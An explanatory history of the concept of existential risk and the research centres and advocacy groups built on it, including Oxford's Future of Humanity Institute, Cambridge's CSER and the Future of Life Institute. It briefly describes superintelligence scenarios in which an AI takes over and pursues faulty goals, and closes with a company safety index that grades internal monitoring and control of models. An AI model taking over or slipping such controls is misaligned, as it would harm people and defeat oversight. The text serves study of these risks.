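# How "Existential Risk" Entered Research Centres and Policy Documents

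## The 2002 definition and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

Existential risk is the risk of a disaster that would either kill everyone or permanently deprive the survivors of most of what they might otherwise have achieved. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in 2002. Within about twenty years, it appeared in the names of university centres, in a United States statute and in a United Nations resolution. Bostrom founded the first research group to take up the subject, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford University in 2005. The university closed it in 2024.

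People had worried about the end of humanity long before that. Beard and Torres (2024) trace the idea of extinction by natural causes in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, from Byron and Mary Shelley to the physicists who warned the public about nuclear weapons after 1945. A single field covering all such dangers, which they call existential risk studies, emerged only in the early 2000s. They describe its first phase as openly transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans, and Bostrom was one of them. The journalist Tom Ough notes in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

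### What Bostrom defined

The paper began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology. Bostrom called the paper a "beefed-up version" of that talk in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice asking for comments. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population or everybody. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would be harmed. Harm is endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it, and terminal if they can't. Combining scope and intensity gives six categories. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential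 risks are global and terminal, and a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom's "terminal" risks include fates other than death. His personal examples include severe brain injury and life in prison, and the second half of the definition applies the same idea to the whole species. He still excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He used "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make at the time. He therefore counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have done so.

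He then divided the bad outcomes into four classes. Three of the four definitions use the words "posthuman" or "posthumanity", which refer to the stage that transhumanists hope people will reach.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills | Yes |
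| Crunch | Humans live on but can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild, because the easily mined coal and oil are gone | No |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but as a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable | One human mind, copied into a computer, improves itself and imposes its own preferences on the world | No |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what people value | Colonisers of space compete until only those who spend everything on further colonising are left | Not necessarily |

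Bostrom twice lists a badly designed superintelligence (an artificial mind far more capable than any human mind). He classes it as a "bang" if it kills everyone and a "shriek" if it takes over and carries out faulty goals.

The breadth of the definition creates a problem, which Bostrom partly admitted. Nobody can say what counts as a shriek without first saying what is desirable. If a good future has to include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth passage to posthumanity would be a major existential risk if it took eighty years, because almost all of them would be dead. He raised this problem but did not resolve it. A similar problem affects crunches such as "technological arrest", where the transition to a posthuman world proves too hard. A reader with no wish to become posthuman might reasonably refuse to call that a disaster.

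Some institutions use "existential risk" only for the risk that no humans survive, which is more clearly called extinction risk. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for the risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one unless it led to something worse.

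Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He added that even 1% would deserve serious attention, given the stakes. His 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, explains why he rated the stakes so high. A civilisation spread across the reachable stars could hold an enormous number of lives, and he cited a speculative estimate that each century of delay in getting there forfeits at least 10^46 of them in our galactic supercluster alone. However, the universe will last so long that a delay loses only a small part of the total, while an existential disaster loses nearly all of it. Anyone who adds up welfare this way should therefore put safety before speed. The argument has much less force for people who don't think that failing to create a life is a loss.

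It became one of the roots of longtermism, the ethical view that effects on the far future matter greatly, often above all, in deciding what to do now. Longtermism spread through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find ways to do the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to start the movement in Oxford, and it focused at first on global poverty. The movement's largest funder of work on existential risk has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

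### Martin's money and the early years

The institute's first funder was James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom, by then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, heard about Martin's plans from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, though Ough could find only second-hand versions of the story. A small portion of the gift paid for the institute for three years.

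The fullest insider account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and another transhumanist, joined the institute in January 2006 and stayed until it closed. He warns that his history "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

Existential risk was not the institute's main work at first. Its first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, in which the Oxford team studied ways to improve people's thinking. Bostrom's three salaried researchers produced what the grant required and tried to keep some time free for the questions they cared about. Sandberg quotes a complaint from those years that, for lack of unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots". The institute still produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg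 concedes that a fair amount of this work was perhaps written to satisfy grants.

Sandberg also collected the mission statements from the institute's website between 2005 and 2020. They are about humanity's long-term prospects, "big picture questions" and a flourishing future, but none contains the phrase "existential risk". The institute treated the term as the name of a research topic, while a sister centre that opened at Cambridge in 2012 included it in its name.

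### Turning a definition into research

In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book with chapters on threats such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in building an academic community. The wider term "global catastrophic risk" probably helped, because a specialist in asteroids could contribute without holding any view on posthumanity.

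Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers can't calculate a rate of extinction from past cases. Much of the institute's more technical research was about finding ways around this problem.

In a 2010 paper, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described an effect they called the anthropic shadow. People can only look back from a planet where no earlier disaster prevented them from evolving. Its geological record will therefore tend to show fewer of the worst disasters than the true hazard rate would produce, and estimates of the rate based directly on that record will be too low.

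Another, by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg in the same year, dealt with very small probabilities. Suppose a safety study puts the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth at one in a billion. The study itself may contain a mistake, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | study sound) × P(study sound) + P(disaster | study flawed) × P(study flawed)

If one such study in a thousand has a serious flaw, the risk from a flawed argument can easily exceed the risk the study calculates, and "one in a billion" is a poor guide to the real danger. "Probing the Improbable" applied this reasoning to actual accelerator studies and found the earlier risk analysis somewhat flawed, but it did not show that accelerators are dangerous. The practical lesson was to check the argument several times, by independent routes.

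In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used evidence from the fossil record to estimate an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from natural hazards. Sandberg thinks this makes a strong case that human-made risk is higher, but the limit alone does not quite support that conclusion. A low limit on natural risk shows that volcanoes and asteroids are unlikely to wipe out humanity in the next century. Estimating human-made risk requires separate evidence, and there is little of it for technologies that do not yet exist.

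Bostrom also worked on the concept itself in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy*. Its title was a claim about what governments should put first. Sandberg credits the paper and the 2008 book with consolidating the topic. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord tied existential risk to the expected value of the future. This allowed for an opposite concept, "existential hope", the chance that things go much better than expected.

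### The turn to AI, and the large grants

In 2002 Bostrom had listed the "bangs" roughly in order of probability. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. By about 2011 badly programmed superintelligence had become the institute's leading concern.

The change came partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile the staff had concluded that the ethics of enhancement was likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 they held their first conference specifically on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind spoke, and they hired two technical researchers on AI safety in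 2011 and 2012. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, with public praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and much more money followed. Sandberg gives these figures:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| The same school, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
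| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, AI safety grants | 2015 | $1.8m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

The European Research Council added €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to about six times the total the Martin School had given, and they had few conditions, so the institute could choose its own subjects. Amlin, by contrast, had wanted research on whether insurers run a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models, which Sandberg considered useful but not a natural fit. The institute set up a biosafety team, a programme on the governance of AI (2017) and a two-year scheme for young researchers (2018). Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff.

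Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, was the main attempt to bring the whole subject to general readers. Ord examined each danger in turn, including climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, and put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Sandberg calls it the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. That is truer of the term than of the subject, since Beard and Torres give priority to Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes*, from 1979. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord at the UN General Assembly in 2021, and Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office.

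By then the institute could no longer spend its money freely. The 2018 grant was, at the time, the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, and a large part of it stayed unspent. According to Sandberg, this was because the institute could hire only through the faculty's administrators, who had little capacity for the task, and the faculty then froze hiring altogether. One small grant, already approved by both the funder and the university, took 308 emails to reach an account the institute could spend from. Staff jokingly turned this into a unit, "the Oxford". A more serious case came during the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project, was offered philanthropic money to extend it to the whole world before the second wave. Accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, and the extension never happened.

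These complaints come from one side of a dispute, but they show why a £13.3 million gift could not achieve what its donor presumably wanted.

### The closure

The main dates are undisputed. A freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute's farewell statement and Sandberg's report both attribute the freeze to the faculty. Ough attributes it to the university, dates it to late 2020, and adds that negotiations occasionally eased it. The freeze had severe effects. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and by June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level.

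Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", a charge Oxford never answered in public. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough put detailed questions to the university and received only its general statement that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided to close the institute after such a review. A spokesperson told Cherwell, for its article *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, that the decision had been "difficult", and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

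The Oxford Times opened its report with Musk's funding, and according to Ough, the *Guardian* put it in its headline. Cherwell, a student newspaper, put Musk's 2015 gift at £1 million, which was far less than Open Philanthropy gave. Cherwell took its headline from Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of the movement's sharpest critics. Torres also co-wrote the history of the field with Beard. Cherwell's reporters recalled two scandals as well. In late 2022, the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer of effective altruism, collapsed in fraud. In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology along with a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

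Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had led to the closure and was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The timing partly supports this, because the freeze came about two years before either scandal, so neither can have started the trouble. The scandals may well have made it harder to save the institute, at a time when senior staff were looking for ways to do so, including a move to the Faculty of Physics.

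Much of the criticism of the institute comes from people who worked there. Sandberg admits that "we did not invest enough in university politics". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member who later helped start the Cambridge centre, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt, who had built the scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

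The faculty also seems unlikely to have objected to the subject itself. It housed the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style and outlasted Bostrom's group. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new lab in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff. Most likely, the institute had outgrown the faculty, judged its work by different standards, and neglected the relationship until the faculty no longer wanted to continue it. In a eulogy at an Oxford pub, Ord called the institute's death "over-determined".

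The institute's staff mostly stayed in the field. By 2025 Ord was working with MacAskill at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no tie to the university, and Sandberg had joined a new institute for futures research in Stockholm. Bostrom told Ough that he had had enough of academia.

Opinion on the research is divided. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Ough that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their public prominence with substantial work, although he finds their picture of one AI system taking over the world out of date. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, considers a good part of its output to have been low quality and perhaps even harmful. She mainly objects to treating existential risks such as AI, pandemics and climate change separately, when the same institutions and incentives may be raising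 all of them. Factory farming, for example, makes new pandemics more likely, and better protective equipment does not change that. The usual reply from the institute's side was that looking for such upstream causes is sound but unlikely to produce quick results for a small institution.

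## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began with a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, agreed that global catastrophic risk needed far more research. They approached Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had estimated in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* that civilisation had about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres consider that figure of little scientific value, but they credit Rees with drawing scholars and the public to the subject. The three men founded CSER in 2012.

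At an anniversary panel, Tallinn recalled that the founders had different centres in mind: one with strong links to the British government, one that would give the topic more impact in the world, and one that would do deep academic research (CSER, 2021). He thought the field lacked money, talent and reputation in 2011, and that having "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in one title later helped its reputation. The name also carried some risk. When Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the first postdocs, arrived, she found press articles about "supermen saving the world" and worried that people would dismiss the centre as hype or a vanity project.

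### A name first, then a staff

The founders announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, became acting manager while still employed there. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, posted about nine months after the launch, a donation from Jaan Tallinn paid for part of his time and for lectures, workshops and fundraising. An existing Cambridge humanities centre hosted the new one.

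Ó hÉigeartaigh brought experience of running this kind of research, and the Oxford institute was a partner in applying for grants. In January 2013 the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Bostrom, Price, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta as lead investigators. The application passed two rounds, and the managers hoped to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if it succeeded. It presumably failed, since the first postdocs did not start until September 2015.

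For almost three years, the centre had a well-known name and advisers such as Stephen Hawking, but no postdoctoral researchers. That delay probably explains why sources date the centre differently. CSER's *About us* describes the founders' plans in 2012, while the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, a job notice from late 2024, gives 2015 as the year it was established but doesn't explain the date.

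Tallinn remained connected to the centre's funding. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* lists more than $200,000 in funding for the centre by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants come largely from his donations. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later funded the centre's directorship. Other support included a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant that helped pay for the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk.

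CSER uses "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom did. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", which covers his "bangs" and some of his "crunches" but not a prosperous society that never becomes posthuman. The centre's remit is wider than his in one respect, though, because a collapse need not be permanent.

### Expert judgement and policy

CSER often relies on structured expert elicitation when records of past disasters are no help. This method collects expert opinion in a way that limits the effect of individual bias. In a common version, each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the differences, and everyone then answers again in private. This gives senior or very confident people less influence than they would have in an ordinary meeting, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

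*Existential risk*, the University of Cambridge's account of the centre's impact, credits this method with producing a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers from CSER wrote it with colleagues from the Oxford institute, OpenAI and other organisations. They considered how AI might help people break into computer systems, carry out physical attacks (with drones, for instance) and manipulate politics, and suggested ways to reduce these dangers, including assessing the risks of some kinds of research before publishing it. Most of the harms they discussed fell far short of extinction.

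The university says the centre's work changed international norms on publishing AI research. This is hard to check, because the university doesn't name a norm that changed, and AI companies also had commercial reasons to publish less. More concretely, it says CSER's team helped create an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, an informal group of members interested in the topic, and inspired a campaign for a Future Generations Bill. It counts the campaign, rather than the passage of a law, as the achievement.

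CSER also says that workshops it co-organised at the Vatican contributed to the papal encyclical on climate change. The encyclical came out in June 2015, three months before the centre's first postdocs started, so probably much of the credit belongs to Dasgupta, who organised a major Vatican workshop and chaired the centre's management board. Governments and international bodies have asked the centre for advice, but there is much less evidence that the advice changed what they did.

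### From single hazards to global systems

Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into three "waves", each with its own values and methods.

| Wave | Main values | Usual way of studying risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from 2002 | Reaching a posthuman future and creating as much wellbeing as possible | List the possible causes of disaster and trace each one to its result |
| Effective altruist, after 2009 | Doing the most good, often for people in the far future | Compare actions by expected value, and favour important, neglected and solvable problems |
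| Systems-based, in recent years | No single ethical theory | Study what makes societies fragile and how failures spread |

The paper does not claim that each wave replaced the one before, and many researchers have moved between waves. Beard worked at CSER, where much of the systems-based research took place, so the paper is partly a history of its authors' own side of the field.

The main change was in what researchers thought a risk consists of. Three scholars at the University of Copenhagen, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, borrowed a distinction from the study of ordinary disasters. A hazard is the event that strikes a society, a vulnerability is a weakness in that society, and exposure is the connection between the two. A huge volcanic eruption, for example, is a hazard, and the world's dependence on regular harvests is a vulnerability. Dust that blocks sunlight worldwide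 exposes those harvests to the eruption. The three scholars used the term "boring apocalypse" for the possibility that a weak enough society might collapse after quite a small shock.

In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER turned similar ideas into a system for classifying global catastrophes. For each scenario they asked which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. A regional famine does not threaten humanity unless something spreads it, such as dust in the atmosphere, a trade network or a pathogen. Classifying catastrophes this way can help planners prepare without knowing which one will happen. A plan for feeding people without sunlight, for example, could help after an eruption, an asteroid strike or a nuclear war.

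CSER's researchers came to treat climate change in the same way. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the anniversary panel that the right question was how climate change could make the world less safe, by worsening other dangers and leaving people less able to cope with them, not how it could kill everyone.

The ethical change was just as large. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, complained that the field favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow, messy ones such as soil erosion and water shortages. She also thought a catastrophe would be bad because it would harm living people, not because it would prevent future lives. On her view, an existential catastrophe is only slightly more important than a lesser global one.

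In exchange, these researchers define their terms less precisely than their predecessors did, as Beard and Torres concede. The philosopher Adrian Currie, for example, described an existential risk as a threat to "some thing's existence", which could apply to a culture as well as a species. If soil loss, unemployment and weak institutions can all contribute to existential risk, the concept is not much help in deciding what to work on first. The older approach also still works well for some hazards, such as asteroids, which are best dealt with by finding them early and deflecting them, however fragile society is.

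### Is the definition undemocratic?

Carla Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp of CSER attacked the field's foundations more directly in *Democratising Risk*, a paper they first circulated in 2021. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" still dominates the field (Cremer and Kemp 2024). They say it combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, including by bringing more happy people into existence.

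Cremer and Kemp begin their case with the definition of existential risk. In 2013 Bostrom explained humanity's potential in terms of "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. By this definition, permanently failing to reach it is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technical progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find it strange to put these in the same category.

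Cremer and Kemp then argue that few people share the values behind the definition. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp object to a small group with wealthy backers setting the terms for a question that concerns everyone, especially when politicians are listening, though they do not say that unpopular views must be false. They add that such a group might recommend measures that do more harm than the risks they are meant to reduce.

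"Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and the Centre's Luke Kemp, argues that researchers should separate the study of how extinction and global catastrophe could happen from the ethics of whether extinction would be bad and what kind of society is best. It also calls for a wider range of researchers and more public deliberation over the field's recommendations.

The best reply to Cremer and Kemp is that people don't need to share Bostrom's ethics to want to prevent these disasters. Beard and Torres say that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, or even allowing it, though most give this less weight than utilitarianism does. In work from 2015 and 2019, Seth Baum found that concern for the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophes, although a few make sense only if the far future counts too. Neither argument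 was a direct answer to Cremer and Kemp.

This reply mostly succeeds for extinction and collapse, since a utilitarian and a religious conservative can both support better defences against pandemics. It doesn't justify including a permanent halt in technology in the definition. Cremer and Kemp are right that agreement on the danger does not settle how much to spend, because someone who counts trillions of possible future people will accept far greater sacrifices today than someone who doesn't.

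Their argument has weak points. Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, as two crimes can. They call the techno-utopian view "fringe", but they also say that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas. The surveys they cite on future lives give mixed results that depend on the wording. Deliberation among people alive today leaves out future generations, who have a great deal at stake. Researchers cannot remove values from the subject entirely, because someone has to decide which losses count as catastrophic.

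The critique is therefore strong against the 2002 and 2013 definitions but weaker against the field as a whole. Kemp himself has since co-written a paper that defines existential risk more modestly, as the risk of human extinction or of catastrophes "judged to be of a similar magnitude", such as permanent global collapse. This definition leaves out posthumanity, though people can still disagree about who should judge the magnitude.

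### Counting the literature

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic attempt to measure the field. It draws on a July 2024 search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, which found 3,437 documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

Many of these papers were false positives, meaning they used the search terms in a different sense. A medical researcher may use "existential risk" for what a serious illness does to a patient, and a climate researcher for a threat to the survival or basic needs of a single community. "Global catastrophic risk" produces fewer false positives because hardly anyone outside the field uses it.

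To deal with this, the team compared reference lists. Two papers that cite many of the same works are probably about related subjects, so a computer can sort the collection into clusters. The researchers dropped very small clusters and papers with little or no overlap with the rest. They then read titles and abstracts and removed any cluster that most of the team judged irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents in ten main clusters, with AI the largest and climate change close behind. Some of the discarded documents were relevant but had too few references in common with the others.

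The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These counts include some false positives and some papers that mention the terms only in passing, but a separate collection that researchers checked by hand shows the same trend. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications, and about three quarters of all authors were men. Baum and David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after disasters, published the most. Small groups of authors wrote most of the papers on the field's foundations and on food security, but authorship was less concentrated in the other clusters. These findings give some support to Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who does the research, although they can't show whether the results are biased.

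The numbers measure the spread of two phrases better than the amount of research on danger. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scholars have studied it for decades. Many of them probably never used either phrase, so the search would have missed their work.

### The centre since 2023

In 2023 CSER became part of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. The institute also houses the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million project that CSER had launched in 2016, and a centre for human-inspired AI.

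In July of the same year, Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over from the interim director, Ó hÉigeartaigh. Connelly had run a programme on the history and future of planetary threats and, according to CSER (2023), was writing a book on "the history of the end of the world". The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists a $1 million grant to the centre and says that the funder's support over the previous year had made a five-year directorship possible. Without it, the funder added, CSER could not have recruited a director.

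Connelly stayed for about a year and a half of those five years before returning to Columbia as a vice dean for AI. CSER still had no permanent director's post more than nine years after its first postdocs arrived, and it advertised for a successor from January 2025, initially for only one year. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* explains that this would allow time to make the case for a permanent post, which would depend on the success of a new master's degree. The new director would also have to raise funds and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

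S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, became director in March 2025. She still held the post in May 2026, although it had been advertised for one year. That month, the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reported on a free textbook and online course she had developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. The course covers nuclear weapons, possible cyber-attacks on warhead facilities and the public's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. The centre has thus returned to the nuclear threat, which first drew Rees to the subject when he was a student in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

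The master's degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, took its first students in October 2025. It lasts nine months full-time or 21 months part-time, and CSER also offers a PhD under the same title. The title omits the word "existential", although the course, as described in UniversityDB's *Global Risk and Resilience*, includes a grounding in "Global Catastrophic and Existential Risk". The broader title fits how the centre's research has developed and may be easier to explain to an employer.

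## The Future of Life Institute, the Stanford initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory

Jaan Tallinn, one of the Cambridge centre's founders, also helped start the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which held its launch event at MIT in May 2014. His co-founders were the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI is a nonprofit independent of any university and is better known for conferences, grants, open letters and lobbying than for research papers.

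### FLI's conferences and money

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought about 80 AI researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and ethicists to Puerto Rico for a conference. Few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before then, according to Ariel Conn (2015), who wrote FLI's review of the year. Almost everyone at the conference signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. At the end, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to fund that research.

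FLI received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a grant notice from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. FLI's announcement of the awards, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, lists one grant for a research centre, $1.5 million for Bostrom at Oxford. Sandberg puts the Oxford institute's total at $1.8 million, about a quarter of the round.

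The university's announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), described a joint £1 million grant to the Oxford and Cambridge centres. That was worth roughly $1.5 million at the time, so it was probably the same money. If so, the £1 million that Cherwell later called Musk's gift to the Oxford institute was an FLI grant shared with Cambridge and partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

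FLI held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, in California, in January 2017. It produced 23 principles for AI, one of which is that planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" should be in proportion to their expected impact. The other principles cover matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, so people could sign the list without thinking much about extinction. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018.

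FLI also has a formal connection with the United Nations. According to *Our history*, FLI's own timeline, it became "Civil Society Co-Champion" in June 2019 for a recommendation on AI in the Secretary-General's programme on digital cooperation. As co-champion, it hosted a consultation on AI and peace in September 2020. In *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022), FLI told the UN's disarmament office that the consultation had shown a need for wider participation, more involvement from companies and something firmer than guiding principles. The role gave FLI no vote but let it organise discussions, which were about disarmament rather than extinction.

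FLI's largest known gift by far came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, though Musk is the donor most often associated with the institute. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts Buterin's 2021 donation at $665.8 million, more than 60 times what Musk had promised. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund as of July 2022. FLI therefore depends much less on Open Philanthropy, the field's usual funder, than the Oxford institute did.

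### From safeguarding life to "a human future"

In 2015, the mission statement of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentioned "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future" but not existential risk, a term FLI used elsewhere. That October, FLI relaunched its website to cover AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as possible existential risks. In 2021 it began a $25 million grant programme on "the most extreme risks to life on earth", which it equated with existential risks. That description is looser than Bostrom's definition of existential risk and leaves out the loss of humanity's potential.

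In September 2025, FLI's homepage opened with the aim of steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". By May 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy, the page opened with "Fighting for a human future", and the mission came further down. The description of AI had changed even more, from one that began with recommendation algorithms, chatbots and self-driving cars to a warning about an uncontrollable force that "disempowers most people, enables terrorism, and replaces us".

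FLI still used the older term in August 2026, when *Our mission*, a separate page on its site, listed reducing "existential risk" as one of its aims. The new slogan probably suits FLI's campaigning better, because someone worried about losing a job to AI can support "a human future" without thinking that humanity might die out. The slogan also makes it harder to tell which danger a supporter has in mind.

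### Grading companies on "existential safety"

The word "existential" remains prominent in FLI's twice-yearly report card on AI companies. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, one of which is existential safety. FLI defines this as how ready companies are to deal with extreme dangers from later AI that equals or surpasses people. It has four indicators:

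- whether the company has published a credible and detailed strategy for preventing catastrophe
- whether it monitors and controls its own models when staff use them internally
- how much relevant safety research it publishes
- how far it supports outside researchers with money, mentoring or access to its models

FLI's staff collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies. Each expert covered only the areas they knew, weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and gave each company a letter grade in each of those areas. FLI then averaged the grades.

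| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered FLI's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Existential safety was the industry's weakest area. Reviewers gave companies some credit for research into how models work internally and for monitoring models' written reasoning, but one objected that "detection is not prevention".

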